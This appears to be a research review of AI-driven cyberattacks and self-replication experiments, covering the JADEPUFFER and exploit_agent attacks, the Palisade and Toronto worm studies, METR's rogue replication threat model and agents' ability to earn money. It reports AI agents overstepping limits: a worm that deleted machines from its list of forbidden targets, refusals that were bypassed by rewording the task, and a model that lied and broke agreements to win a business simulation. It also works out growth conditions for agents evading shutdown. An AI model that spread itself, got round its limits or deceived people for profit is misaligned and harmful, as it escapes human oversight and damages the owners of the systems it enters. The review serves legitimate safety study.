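Progress has been faster than Ee and colleagues assumed, especially in hacking. On their trend, the hacking horizon would have reached 12 hours in about August 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing the AI Security Institute's six longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. That is about 15 months ahead of the trend, though six tasks may be too few to be sure.

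In February 2026 the AI Security Institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking from 8 months to 4.7, and it calculated that METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software. Putting these rates into the original calculation moves the software date from late 2028 to late summer 2027, and the hacking date from 2030 to spring 2028. The stricter six-month horizon would be reached between mid-2028 and spring 2029. These dates are rough, partly because the new doubling times are for 80% reliability and the starting points are for 50%. The milestones may arrive even sooner, since both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than the faster trend.

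The weak point is the length of the tasks. A 192-hour task is 16 times as long as the longest one in the institute's hacking tests. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer in its software tests from 14 to 31, but it had timed humans on only five of those 31. Nobody has measured whether an agent that is reliable for a day stays reliable for a month, which would require it to remember what it has done and notice when its plan has gone wrong.

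The forecast also depends on whichever required skill AI systems acquire last. A system that could attack any network would still not be a HACCA if it couldn't pay for its own computers or avoid being switched off, and the ranges and ExploitGym don't test those operational abilities. For the offensive half of the definition, 2028 now looks like a better guess than 2030, but the hacking results provide little evidence about the operational half.

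### What the tests leave out

The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and ExploitGym all lack a defender who reacts, which is their most important omission. An agent in an undefended range can try a hundred easily detected attack methods and lose only time. In a company with security staff on watch, the third attempt might trigger an alarm, and somebody might disconnect the machine. An agent that scores well by trying everything could therefore do badly against a competent security team.

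Tests with live defenders are expensive, and their results are hard to compare because they depend on the defenders' skill. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) acknowledge these drawbacks in the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, but argue that such tests are now necessary because simpler ones are no longer hard enough for AI. The AI Security Institute announced in May that it was adding active defences to its own tests.

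Safeguards are a second difference between the tests and ordinary use. The institute tested the models on Zero Energy with their safeguards against hacking disabled, and Wang and colleagues did the same for ExploitGym. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5, 88% of them before the agent had used a tool. The high scores are therefore evidence of the models' capability and of what someone who had bypassed the safeguards could do, not of what an ordinary customer can do.

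Finally, testers choose one target for each range, whereas real attackers can make up for a low success rate by trying thousands of organisations.

### The first field cases: directed intrusion

At the start of 2026, experts generally agreed that AI could help with cyberattacks but not run them. According to TechInformed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described fully autonomous attacks as still limited because AI could not reliably complete long, multi-stage attacks without human help. Agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple mistakes.

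The best-known case at the time was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how an attacker used groups of Claude Code agents against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The agents did 80–90% of the tactical work on their own, from exploring networks to stealing data, and sent requests at rates no human could match. In a case Anthropic had found in June, people still directed the operation closely.

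A human operator directed this intrusion and assigned the agents their work. The 80–90% figure covers only tactical operations, so it leaves out decisions about the campaign's purpose. The remaining 10–20% could matter a great deal, because it may have included the hardest steps. Both the figure and the attribution to a Chinese state-sponsored group come from Anthropic, and the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* reports the attribution as Anthropic's finding.

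Criminals soon handed over larger parts of the work. In the second quarter of 2026, one attacker, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a set of agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents searched for passwords and other credentials on a large scale. According to CyberInsider, the attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours, and SiliconANGLE adds that the agents fixed their own problems without an operator. But the attacker had broken in before the agents started, so the intrusion was not unaided. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report from Google Threat Intelligence Group, described the case in September. According to Riley, Google's group had not by then seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

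A campaign against users of PaperCut, a program for managing printers, shows how much damage attackers can do without clear evidence of AI autonomy. They hit hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in the program became public. The security company GreyNoise, which tracked the campaign, believes that they used AI models to build their tools. In one network they went from first access to full administrator rights within minutes. Attackers take about 11 hours on average to first attempt to gain such rights, according to figures that Ee and colleagues collected. Because this evidence doesn't establish whether people or AI chose the steps, it is safest to classify the campaign as directed intrusion.

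### JADEPUFFER

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported a ransomware attack that it named JADEPUFFER. In this kind of attack, the attacker locks a victim's data and demands payment to release it. Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER* quotes Sysdig calling it "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end by a large language model". The AI agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, then moved to its intended target and attacked the victim's main database.

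Sysdig inferred from the attacker's code that a model was in charge. Expert Insights' *Sysdig Uncovers First Known Agentic AI Run Ransomware Campaign* lists some of the signs. The code contained running explanations, which models add by default and people rarely write in throwaway commands. The attacker corrected failed steps faster than a person could, and took one action that made sense only if it had understood a piece of text. These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the commands, but weaker evidence that no human approved any of them, because a person who watched without intervening would leave the same traces.

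The dispute is about that gap. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reports that Aaron Walton, of the security company Expel, believes a human operator still directed the model. If "directed" means only that someone chose the victim and started the agent, Walton and Sysdig may agree on the facts, and the attack could still count as unaided under the earlier definition. If someone also gave the agent instructions during the attack, it was a directed intrusion.

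Walton also thought the operator looked unskilled. The attacker had kept no keys for unlocking the data, so a victim who paid would not have got it back. Walton found no Bitcoin address for the extortion either. The ransom note contained one, but Sysdig suspected that the model had recalled a widely used address from its training data. If anything, the operator's apparent lack of skill supports the view that the attack was autonomous, because it suggests that nobody competent was checking the agent's work. The case also shows that an autonomous attack can destroy a company's data without making the attacker any money.

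Even on Sysdig's account, the attack ranks below an unaided break-in to a defended live system, though above one to a test machine. It got in through an old flaw that the owner had not fixed, and Sysdig itself did not consider the methods novel or sophisticated.

### Google's report of attacks without an operator

Google changed its assessment on 16 November 2026. The new edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which Google's researchers found on a server its owners had left exposed. The system studied security fixes for popular web software as they came out, worked out which flaws they repaired, wrote attacks and launched them at websites. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believe this was the first attack AI ran from start to finish. The code comments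 were in Russian, and data from victims pointed to French media, entertainment and education sites.

Sysdig had used the phrase "end-to-end" four months earlier. The two "firsts" are compatible only because they refer to different things. JADEPUFFER entered through a flaw that had been public for some time. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that exploit_agent was the first case the group had identified in which AI automated all three steps of finding the flaw, writing the attack and using it to get in.

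Vanderlee's description ends at the moment of entry. The server also held scripts for exploring a network further and keeping access to it, but their presence doesn't show whether an agent or a person ran them. The stolen data suggests that some break-ins succeeded, but a person could have collected it afterwards. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the system more cautiously than Google did, as "set up to go" from a published fix to an attempted break-in without a person steering each step.

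The success rate is unknown too. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had broken into, and Matthews notes that some AI-written attacks failed. A related episode suggests that failures are common. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days. Otto says most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. A low success rate may not matter much to the operator of exploit_agent, who can aim it at a very large number of websites.

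If Google is right that exploit_agent ran without a human operator, it belongs with JADEPUFFER among unaided break-ins to weakly defended live systems. Its targets were websites that had not yet installed a fix. Some may have been only hours late, which makes exploit_agent more worrying than an attack on a flaw that has been public for a year. Even an organisation that updates its software every week, which is careful by most standards, could be exposed. However, according to Riley, these tools leave a noisy trail that makes them easier to detect. A company with staff monitoring its systems might have stopped them.

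Other tools described in the November report automate less. One intruder used the open-source system CAIRN during an attack on an American aerospace organisation, and another used a version of PentAGI, a similar system, to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses between late August and early October. Both cases are directed intrusion, because a person ran the operation and the AI handled separate steps.

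None of these cases reaches the highest level. A system like exploit_agent can run for months, but only by repeating a short attack on one website after another. A HACCA would have to stay inside a single well-defended network for weeks, hide from people looking for it, and change its plan when they found part of it. Costello told Information Age that well-resourced states still have an "edge" in such long, targeted operations.

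## Self-copying: what the laboratory tests showed

A system like exploit_agent runs on its operator's computers, so shutting those down stops it. An agent that can also install itself on the machines it breaks into would keep running there.

Self-copying has four stages. The agent must first reach another machine, either by being given access or by breaking in. It must then move its weights and harness there. Next it must start the copy by installing the software that runs a model and getting it to work on unfamiliar hardware. Finally, the copy must answer a question sent to it, because a machine can hold all the right files without running them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) calls the first stage hacking and the rest copying. Earlier experiments tested the two separately, so their success rates are not comparable with those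 of later experiments.

### Copying with access already granted

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, the December 2024 paper by Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested copying without hacking. The researchers deliberately chose two models weaker than the best of the time, Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They gave each model a harness that let it run commands and prompted it to plan ahead. They then told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and left it alone.

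A run succeeded only if a second, separate copy of the model was running at the end. To achieve this, the model had to work out which files and programs it consisted of and get them all running again. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten. Accounts of the experiment differ on whether the copy ran on the same machine or on another one in the local network. Either way, the model already had access, so the experiment didn't test whether it could have gained access by itself.

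Pan and colleagues followed this with a larger study in 2025. In it, 11 of the 32 AI systems tested copied themselves, including one with only 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of trials, again with direct access to the target.

The first paper's title started a dispute about whether AI had really crossed a red line. In support of the claim, AI companies and international statements on AI safety had named copying without human help as a danger point, and nobody helped these models after the first instruction. However, a human had given them that instruction, their access and the harness. The answer depends on whether an instruction to start counts as human help, and on whose red line is meant. OpenAI's highest risk level at the time required a model to survive and make a profit in the wild, far more than Pan and colleagues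 tested.

Nobody can skip the question of definition, because a developer that had promised to pause at "self-replication" would have had to pause under only one of the two readings. The forum post *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* reasonably complains, though, that the debate quickly became "does this count?" when people should have been asking what constraints to change.

### Scoring the parts separately

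RepliBench, a benchmark that Sidney Black and colleagues published in April 2025, covers more of the problem than Pan and colleagues did, but it tests each part separately. Its four groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out of where they are stored, installing them on new computers, and persisting there. According to Air and colleagues' summary, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families.

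That score is generous because it counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts works. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would pass about half the time. Doing the parts separately is also easier than doing them in a row. A model that completes each of four stages half the time, with one attempt at each, gets through all four only about 6% of the time. RepliBench is most useful for showing which parts models can complete, including some, such as obtaining resources, that later experiments left out.

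The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which Air and colleagues cite, shows that models' scores on the institute's self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It records no unprompted attempts at self-replication. The rise is strong evidence of progress, but the 60% score doesn't measure the chance that a model could copy itself across the internet.

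### The Palisade study

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested hacking and copying together. Air and colleagues, who ran the test, believe it was the first in which an AI broke into a machine and then installed a complete working copy of itself there.

Each run used two simulated machines. One held the agent and a set of model weights, and the other ran a web application with a flaw the researchers had built in. The agent received one instruction, to take over the second machine and set up a working copy of the model and its harness there. The instruction named the target but did not describe the flaw, and no human intervened afterwards.

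Air and colleagues tested two kinds of model. The Qwen models could copy themselves because they are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights. The first Qwen agent did the hacking and then launched a second agent to do the copying. Claude and GPT models run only on computers that their developers control, and agents built on them have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had those agents install Qwen3.5-122B instead.

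The study scored eight steps, four for hacking and four for copying. The table gives the number of runs that reached each step, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Step | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 47 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Found the application | 45 | 48 | 35 | 36 |
| Obtained login details | 34 | 28 | 35 | 36 |
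| Logged in to the machine | 31 | 28 | 35 | 34 |
| Gained full control of it | 30 | 28 | 35 | 34 |
| Found the model's files | 12 | 27 | 35 | 34 |
| Got the weights onto the target | 9 | 27 | 35 | 29 |
| Started the copy | 9 | 16 | 34 | 12 |
| Received an answer from the copy | 9 (19%) | 16 (33%) | 29 (81%) | 12 (33%) |

The models failed at different stages. Qwen3.6-27B failed in 20 of its 48 runs before it had any login details, and in another 11 when it tried to start the copy. GPT-5.4 took over the target almost every time but usually couldn't get the copy running. Qwen3.5-122B failed most often around the handover between the two agents, in 18 of its 47 runs. According to Air and colleagues, failures after the handover usually came from slow file transfers or from the agent running out of working memory, so a better harness would probably raise the scores.

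Progress between model generations was very fast. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16% and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 81%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 reached 33%. But the older models could already hack the target. Opus 4 gained full control in all 36 of its runs, and GPT-5 did so in 45 of 47. Nearly all the improvement was therefore in moving and starting the copy, which is closer to system administration than to hacking. The 81% success rate is little evidence of whether Opus 4.6 could take over a machine that was hard to break into.

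The two scores of 33% are also hard to compare. Air and colleagues say that Qwen3.6-27B "matches" GPT-5.4, but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for each score is roughly 20% to 50%. GPT-5.4 also had to install a model more than four times as large as the one Qwen3.6-27B had to install, and most of its failures came when it tried to start that model.

### Copies that make copies

A single copy is a limited danger if it can't make another. To test whether copies could, Air and colleagues saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and set them to attack new targets with different flaws. At this second hop, 10 of 114 runs (9%) produced a working copy. At the third hop, 6 of the 94 runs without a refusal (6%) did.

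If every copy got only one attempt, success rates of 19%, 9% and 6% would give a complete three-hop chain about once in a thousand tries. The low rates show that chains were fragile under the test conditions, but they don't rule out spread, because a copy in the real world could try again.

A different model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave the agent on the first machine one instruction. It broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself and passed the instruction on, and its copies did the same on the third and fourth. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, and ended only because the researchers stopped it. Air and colleagues report one such run and no success rate, so the test shows that such a chain is possible but not how likely it is.

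The percentages above all exclude refusals, and for some models this makes a large difference. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.5-122B falls from 19% to 7% at the first hop and GPT-5.4 from 33% to 15%, while Opus 4.6 falls only to about 72%. Excluding refusals is reasonable for measuring capability, because they were inconsistent, rewording the task often avoided them, and anyone who holds a model's weights can train it to stop refusing. It is less reasonable for measuring a chain of copies, since a copy that refuses ends the chain just as a copy that fails does. At the third hop, the model refused in 327 of 421 runs. The researchers attributed these refusals to the target's name, which appeared in the instruction, and used a substitute target.

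### How far the Palisade results carry

The targets were easy. Each application had a single common flaw, and no firewall, intrusion detection or other defence protected it. Each also stored the login details for the whole machine where anyone who broke into the application could read them. Real applications rarely do this, so a real intruder would usually need several more steps to get from the application to the rest of the machine.

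The agents didn't have to find their targets either. Each target needed powerful graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, and enough disk space for the weights (about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B). Few servers on the public internet have suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to self-replication in the wild is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough.

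Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports a related doubt from outside cybersecurity experts, who did not see an immediate threat because moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. One of them said that a system as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present, given the resources it needs. This is a good objection for the largest models, but it is weaker for the smaller ones Palisade tested. It is weaker still inside organisations that do AI work, where people move model files and start GPU servers every day.

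In a minority of successful runs, the agent found that the model was publicly available on Hugging Face and downloaded a fresh set of weights to the target instead of transferring them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this. It avoids a large transfer out of the first machine, but leaves the agent dependent on a website that could block it.

### The Toronto worm

A worm is malicious software that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks rely on. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 paper by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, describes a worm that works out a new attack for each machine it reaches. The researchers built it around an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU, and they did not retrain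 the model for the job.

The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and small devices such as cameras and printers. Every machine had at least one planted flaw. The worm started with no information about the network and ran for seven days without human direction. The researchers repeated this test 15 times.

On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network, and launched itself on 20.4, or 62%. (Guan and colleagues give the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but that percentage is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws the worm had correctly identified.) The longest line of copies was seven generations. The worm spread slowly compared with ordinary worms, taking about five days to reach half the network.

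Individual attacks failed more often than those totals suggest. In 954 attempts, the worm identified the right flaw 785 times, gained full control 346 times and launched a copy 306 times (32%). The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives a rate of about 37%, apparently by multiplying averages that weight each machine equally. Most failed attacks took the right approach but contained coding errors. The worm still spread because its copies kept retrying machines where earlier attempts had failed.

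Three of the machines had flaws that became public only in 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could read published information about these flaws while it ran, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Like exploit_agent, it could therefore break into machines whose owners are slow to install fixes.

The evidence that the worm spread is good, because Guan and colleagues did not trust its logs and also inspected every machine from outside. They took this precaution because the worm sometimes edited its own code, and on several occasions it removed a machine from a list of forbidden targets before attacking it. The worm could not reach the limits that confined it to the test network, and those limits held.

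### Whether the worm ran on stolen computing power

The paper claims that the worm can run on the machines it infects, at no cost to the attacker. By design, a copy that reaches a machine with a GPU installs the model there. A copy on a weaker machine, such as a printer, sends its prompts to an infected machine that can run the model.

The main experiments did not test this. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so they pooled them for every copy to use. In those runs, the harness spread across the network, but the model's weights stayed where they were.

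Guan and colleagues tested the missing part separately by giving the worm full access to machines with GPUs and having it install the model. In 22 of 32 attempts (69%), it set up the model and launched a copy of itself that used it. In 30 of the 32, it could at least launch a copy that relied on a model elsewhere. The researchers had given the worm ready-made tools for packaging and launching itself because the model kept making mistakes without them.

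In the reported experiments, no copy completed the full sequence of breaking into a machine, running the model on that machine's GPU and using it to attack the next one. The two halves would probably work together, and Palisade's four-machine chain did complete the sequence with another model and harness. But the evidence from Guan and colleagues does not fully support their term "self-sustaining".

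The researchers who built the worm say it could help the world prepare for AI malware (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads*). Not all experts see a reason to panic (Page, 2026, *'You can't patch your way out of it'*).

The design of the network is a strong argument for the doubters. Every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other, none had antivirus software, and nobody was responding to attacks. A company that divides its network into sections and watches the traffic between them would be much harder to infect. The worm was also easy to notice, but the researchers had deliberately left out any means of hiding, so a criminal's version might be harder to detect.

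### Household devices

The need for powerful GPUs may not protect people for long. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic of whether a model could copy itself across cheap internet-connected gadgets such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), agents in these experiments pooled the computing power of several inexpensive devices.

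Small models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The much larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, although the tests were simplified and, according to The Korea Times, lacked some security measures. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach this level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

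Five months earlier, Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model had completed the process in a third of its runs. Hardware probably explains the difference. Palisade's model moved between servers that could each run it easily, whereas a model on household gadgets has to fit itself to weak and unfamiliar devices.

A copy made this way would take days to produce another. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) reports that the researchers based this estimate on Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices at its peak. They call the estimate rough because it relies on one type of device and one past case.

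### Which definitions the results meet

AI systems have met the basic definition of self-replication, in which an agent installs a working copy of itself, including its weights, on another machine. In Palisade's May 2026 tests, Qwen models broke into another machine and then did this. The results do not meet several stricter definitions.

| Definition | Met in the laboratory? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
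| A model starts a working copy of itself where it already has access | Yes | Pan and colleagues' experiments |
| An agent breaks into another machine and installs a working copy of itself | Yes, on easy targets | 33% for Qwen3.6-27B |
| The copy then does the same to a further machine | Yes, at low rates | 9% and 6% at later hops, and one chain over four machines |
| An agent spreads through a varied network, choosing its own targets and taking its weights along | In parts | The Toronto worm spread without its weights and installed a model in a separate test |
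| A leading closed model steals its own weights and installs them elsewhere | Not tested from start to finish | Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen |
| An agent copies itself when nobody has asked it to | No | Every experiment told the agent to copy itself or spread |
| A model can "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" (OpenAI, 2023) | No | No experiment required an agent to earn money or survive outside a laboratory |

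In the closed-model test, the Claude agent succeeded 81% of the time in installing another company's model from files that the researchers had left within its reach. This does not show that Claude can copy itself, which would require getting its own weights out of Anthropic's systems and finding hardware that could run them. The result is still worrying because a closed model that can install an open one can set up agents that nobody controls, and METR's 2023 definition of autonomous replication did not require an agent to steal its own weights.

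The downloads from Hugging Face are a borderline case of self-copying. They count if the definition requires only a working copy on another machine, but not if the agent must move its own weights.

In June 2026, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) said that an agent would need capabilities that current systems "have not fully demonstrated" to escape from where it is running and obtain resources by itself, but that the gap was closing fast. Anthropic's October tests narrowed the gap further by showing that an agent might not need a data centre, but they too took place on a simplified network.

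## What an agent needs to be self-sustaining

Agents in a self-sustaining population must copy themselves at least as fast as people remove the copies. They must also keep finding computing power, either by paying for it or by stealing access. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such a population as one that "outlives the task it was deployed for" and keeps running without anybody's authorisation.

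### The growth condition

Suppose each copy of an agent makes k attempts to copy itself before somebody removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. A copy then leaves k × p successors on average, so the population tends to grow if k × p is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Epidemiologists call this quantity a reproduction number, and EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* calls for estimates of it for several kinds of AI misbehaviour, including autonomous replication.

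Two of Palisade's success rates show how much p matters. At a success rate of one in three, three attempts produce exactly one successor on average, so growth requires at least four. At 6%, 16 attempts produce an average of 0.96 successors and 17 produce 1.02, so growth requires at least 17.

A population that meets the condition can still die out, because a few early failures can end a line that starts from a single agent. If attempts are independent, such a line dies out about 43% of the time when each agent makes 4 attempts with a one-in-three chance of success, and about 96% of the time when each makes 17 attempts with a 6% chance. Releasing many agents at once largely avoids this problem. With a hundred starting agents, the chance that every line dies out is below 2%, even in the 6% case.

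The number of attempts a copy can make depends on how long it survives and how quickly it works. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in their tests, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. At an hour per attempt, a copy could make 240 attempts in 10 days, so the number of copies would grow if more than about 0.4% of attempts succeeded.

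That calculation is too favourable to the agent because the success rates come from easy targets that the researchers had chosen and prepared. If only one machine in a hundred on a real network were suitable, a rate of one in three would become one in 300, and growth would require 301 attempts. The 6% rate would require 1,667. An agent could probably reject many unsuitable machines in much less than an hour, but it would still have to search for the suitable ones.

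The tests also had no defenders, so they provide no evidence about k. Security staff would reduce both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. The success rate would probably also fall as the population grew, because the easiest machines would already be taken and owners would start fixing the flaw the agents relied on. Finally, the formula treats removals as independent events, but copies that share a harness or a hosting company can all be removed on the same day.

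### The money condition

An agent on stolen hardware pays no rent, but the owner has a strong reason to remove it. Rented hardware may last longer if the agent earns enough to pay for it. Air and colleagues estimate that their smaller models cost $1–2 an hour to run, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B costs $5–8. Running continuously for 30 days would therefore cost $720–1,440 for a smaller model and $3,600–5,760 for the larger one.

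An agent that covers its own costs can keep running, but it needs a surplus to pay for new copies. For example, an agent that earns $3 an hour and pays $2 an hour for its server would have $1 an hour left over. If a new copy needs a month's rent in advance, the agent must save $1,440, which takes 60 days. If the cloud company closes such accounts after 45 days on average, the population of agents shrinks even though each one is profitable.

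Agents can reduce these costs by not copying the model's weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 forum post, discusses agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source harness that sends its requests to a model run by an outside provider. The files that distinguish one such agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, so an agent can copy them in about a second and start again on a cheap or even free server. This is not self-replication in the sense that includes copying weights, but a population of these agents could still sustain itself as long as it could pay for access to a model.

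That shortcut makes the agents depend on other companies. The post lists four ways to stop them: the hosting company can close the server, the model provider can refuse the requests, payment companies can cut off the money, and defenders can exploit security flaws in the harness. An agent could avoid the model provider by switching to an open-weight model, but someone would still have to supply the hardware to run it.

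### METR's rogue replication model

In November 2024 METR described how a large population might arise, and called this the rogue replication threat model. As Air and colleagues summarise it, the model treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The route has five steps:

1. A capable model's weights leave its developer's control, because the developer publishes them, a thief takes them or an agent gets them out.
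2. Copies begin to run with nobody in control of them. Somebody may release them deliberately, or they may stop following instructions.
3. The copies earn money, for example through online fraud.
4. They spend the money on computing power, which they rent or buy.
5. They spread across many separate sites, so that closing one site leaves the others running.

METR did not find a decisive obstacle at any of these steps. It thought getting money would be a weak obstacle, because human fraudsters already make a lot from crimes that an agent could commit online. It did not expect identity checks to keep agents from getting hardware, since agents could act through front companies or buy consumer graphics cards. It also thought the authorities would struggle to find most of the hidden sites if the agents were good at staying anonymous.

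That last condition is demanding, and early tests gave some reason to doubt that models could meet it. In the RepliBench tests of 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues found that none of the five leading models yet posed a credible threat of self-replication. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) identifies identity verification as a particular difficulty. These findings don't contradict METR, which asked what a competent agent could do, not what models could do at the time. They are also more than a year old, a long time in this field.

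Experience with malware supports METR's view that shutdown would be hard. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of Emotet, which was spreading again within a year after police from eight countries seized its servers in 2021. But Emotet had human criminals behind it, and a population of agents would have to rebuild on its own.

Scale seems to be a bigger obstacle than any of the five steps. A larger population of agents needs more chips, which makes it easier to notice, and it would have to compete for those chips with companies that can buy them openly. This barrier matters most for the largest models, and Air and colleagues expect it to weaken as small models improve.

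An organisation that deploys agents can also make the first steps towards self-sufficiency harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests limiting the number of agents, their resources and their total spending. A spending limit denies a runaway agent its starting money. A limit on numbers restricts how many copies it can make before it leaves the organisation's systems, but neither limit helps against someone who wants the agents to spread.

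### Whether too many steps have to go right

*We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, a 2024 forum post, argues that people concerned about AI risk discuss this threat too little and calls for a nonproliferation treaty. Sceptics have two main replies.

One objection is that an agent would have to get too many things right to become self-sustaining. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance of success, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is only about 3%. An agent that was careless about hiding or couldn't pay for its servers would fail even if it did everything else well.

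The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful. Earning money online, renting servers and fixing broken software all draw on the same general skills, so a model that can do one is more likely to be able to do the others. In the extreme case, where a single ability determines success at every step, the combined chance is 50% rather than 3%. People may also do some steps for the agent, by publishing the weights or giving it starting money.

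There could also be many attempts. If each had a 3% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 96% chance of at least one success. This argument has the same weakness as the sceptics' calculation, because the attempts wouldn't be independent either. If every agent built on the same model makes the same mistake when it tries to hide, all hundred will fail. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether current models lack one essential skill or are unreliable at several. Tests can help to settle that only if they include the whole sequence.

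Sceptics also reply that a surviving population would not matter much. It would have far less computing power than the leading developers, so its models would soon be out of date, and defenders could use better ones against it. This is a reasonable argument about how much harm the agents could do, but not about whether they could sustain themselves. It is weaker if the leading developers slow down for safety, because agents outside anyone's control would not have to do the same.

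### Can agents earn money?

The best-known trials come from Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses. Its first shop opened in 2025 at Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Anthropic said the agent, a version of Claude, had to manage stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy, while people from Andon restocked the shop for an hourly fee.

The agent was too eager to please its customers and gave away too much. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* describes how Andon appointed a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set sales targets and discourage loss-making deals. The shop eventually became profitable, though perhaps only because customers had grown tired of haggling with it. A later trial at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters in New York went worse. This suggests the profit depended heavily on how hard customers tried to exploit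 the agent. An agent on the open internet would meet people who try much harder than office workers.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven vending machines at AI companies and similar firms, with agents making all the business decisions. By June 2026, the experiment had grown to include AI-run stores and cafés, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). These businesses have real customers, but a human-run company supports them and can supply premises and physical labour. An agent hiding from its developer would have no such partner unless it could hire or deceive one.

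Progress has been faster in simulations. In January 2026, Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, gave running a profitable vending machine as an example of what Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet do. In July, Claude Opus 5 made a record profit of $11,182 in a simulated contest against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

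If the contest covered a simulated year, like Andon's standard test, that profit comes to about $1.28 an hour. This is within the $1–2 an hour it costs to run one of Palisade's smaller models, but well below the $5–8 for the larger one. Even this comparison is generous, because it uses the earnings of a leading model but the running costs of a much weaker one.

Opus 5 won by lying and by breaking 11 agreements, several of them fake deals with competitors to fix prices. In a real market, suppliers and partners would stop dealing with a business like that. This may matter less for a rogue agent, which could abandon one identity and start again under another. The result also shows that an agent may use dishonest methods to pursue an ordinary business goal.

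Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the standard test, which includes dishonest suppliers and averages each model's results over five runs. It is a good test of whether an agent can pursue a goal consistently for a long time. It is less informative about earning money in the real world, where the agent would have to find a business to run, open accounts and avoid being reported.

People have also let agents try to fund themselves on the open internet. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists methods including prediction markets, small freelance jobs, new cryptocurrency tokens and ordinary job applications. Many of these attempts fail and some succeed, but the successes are hard to verify, partly because some people profit from selling guides to making money with agents.

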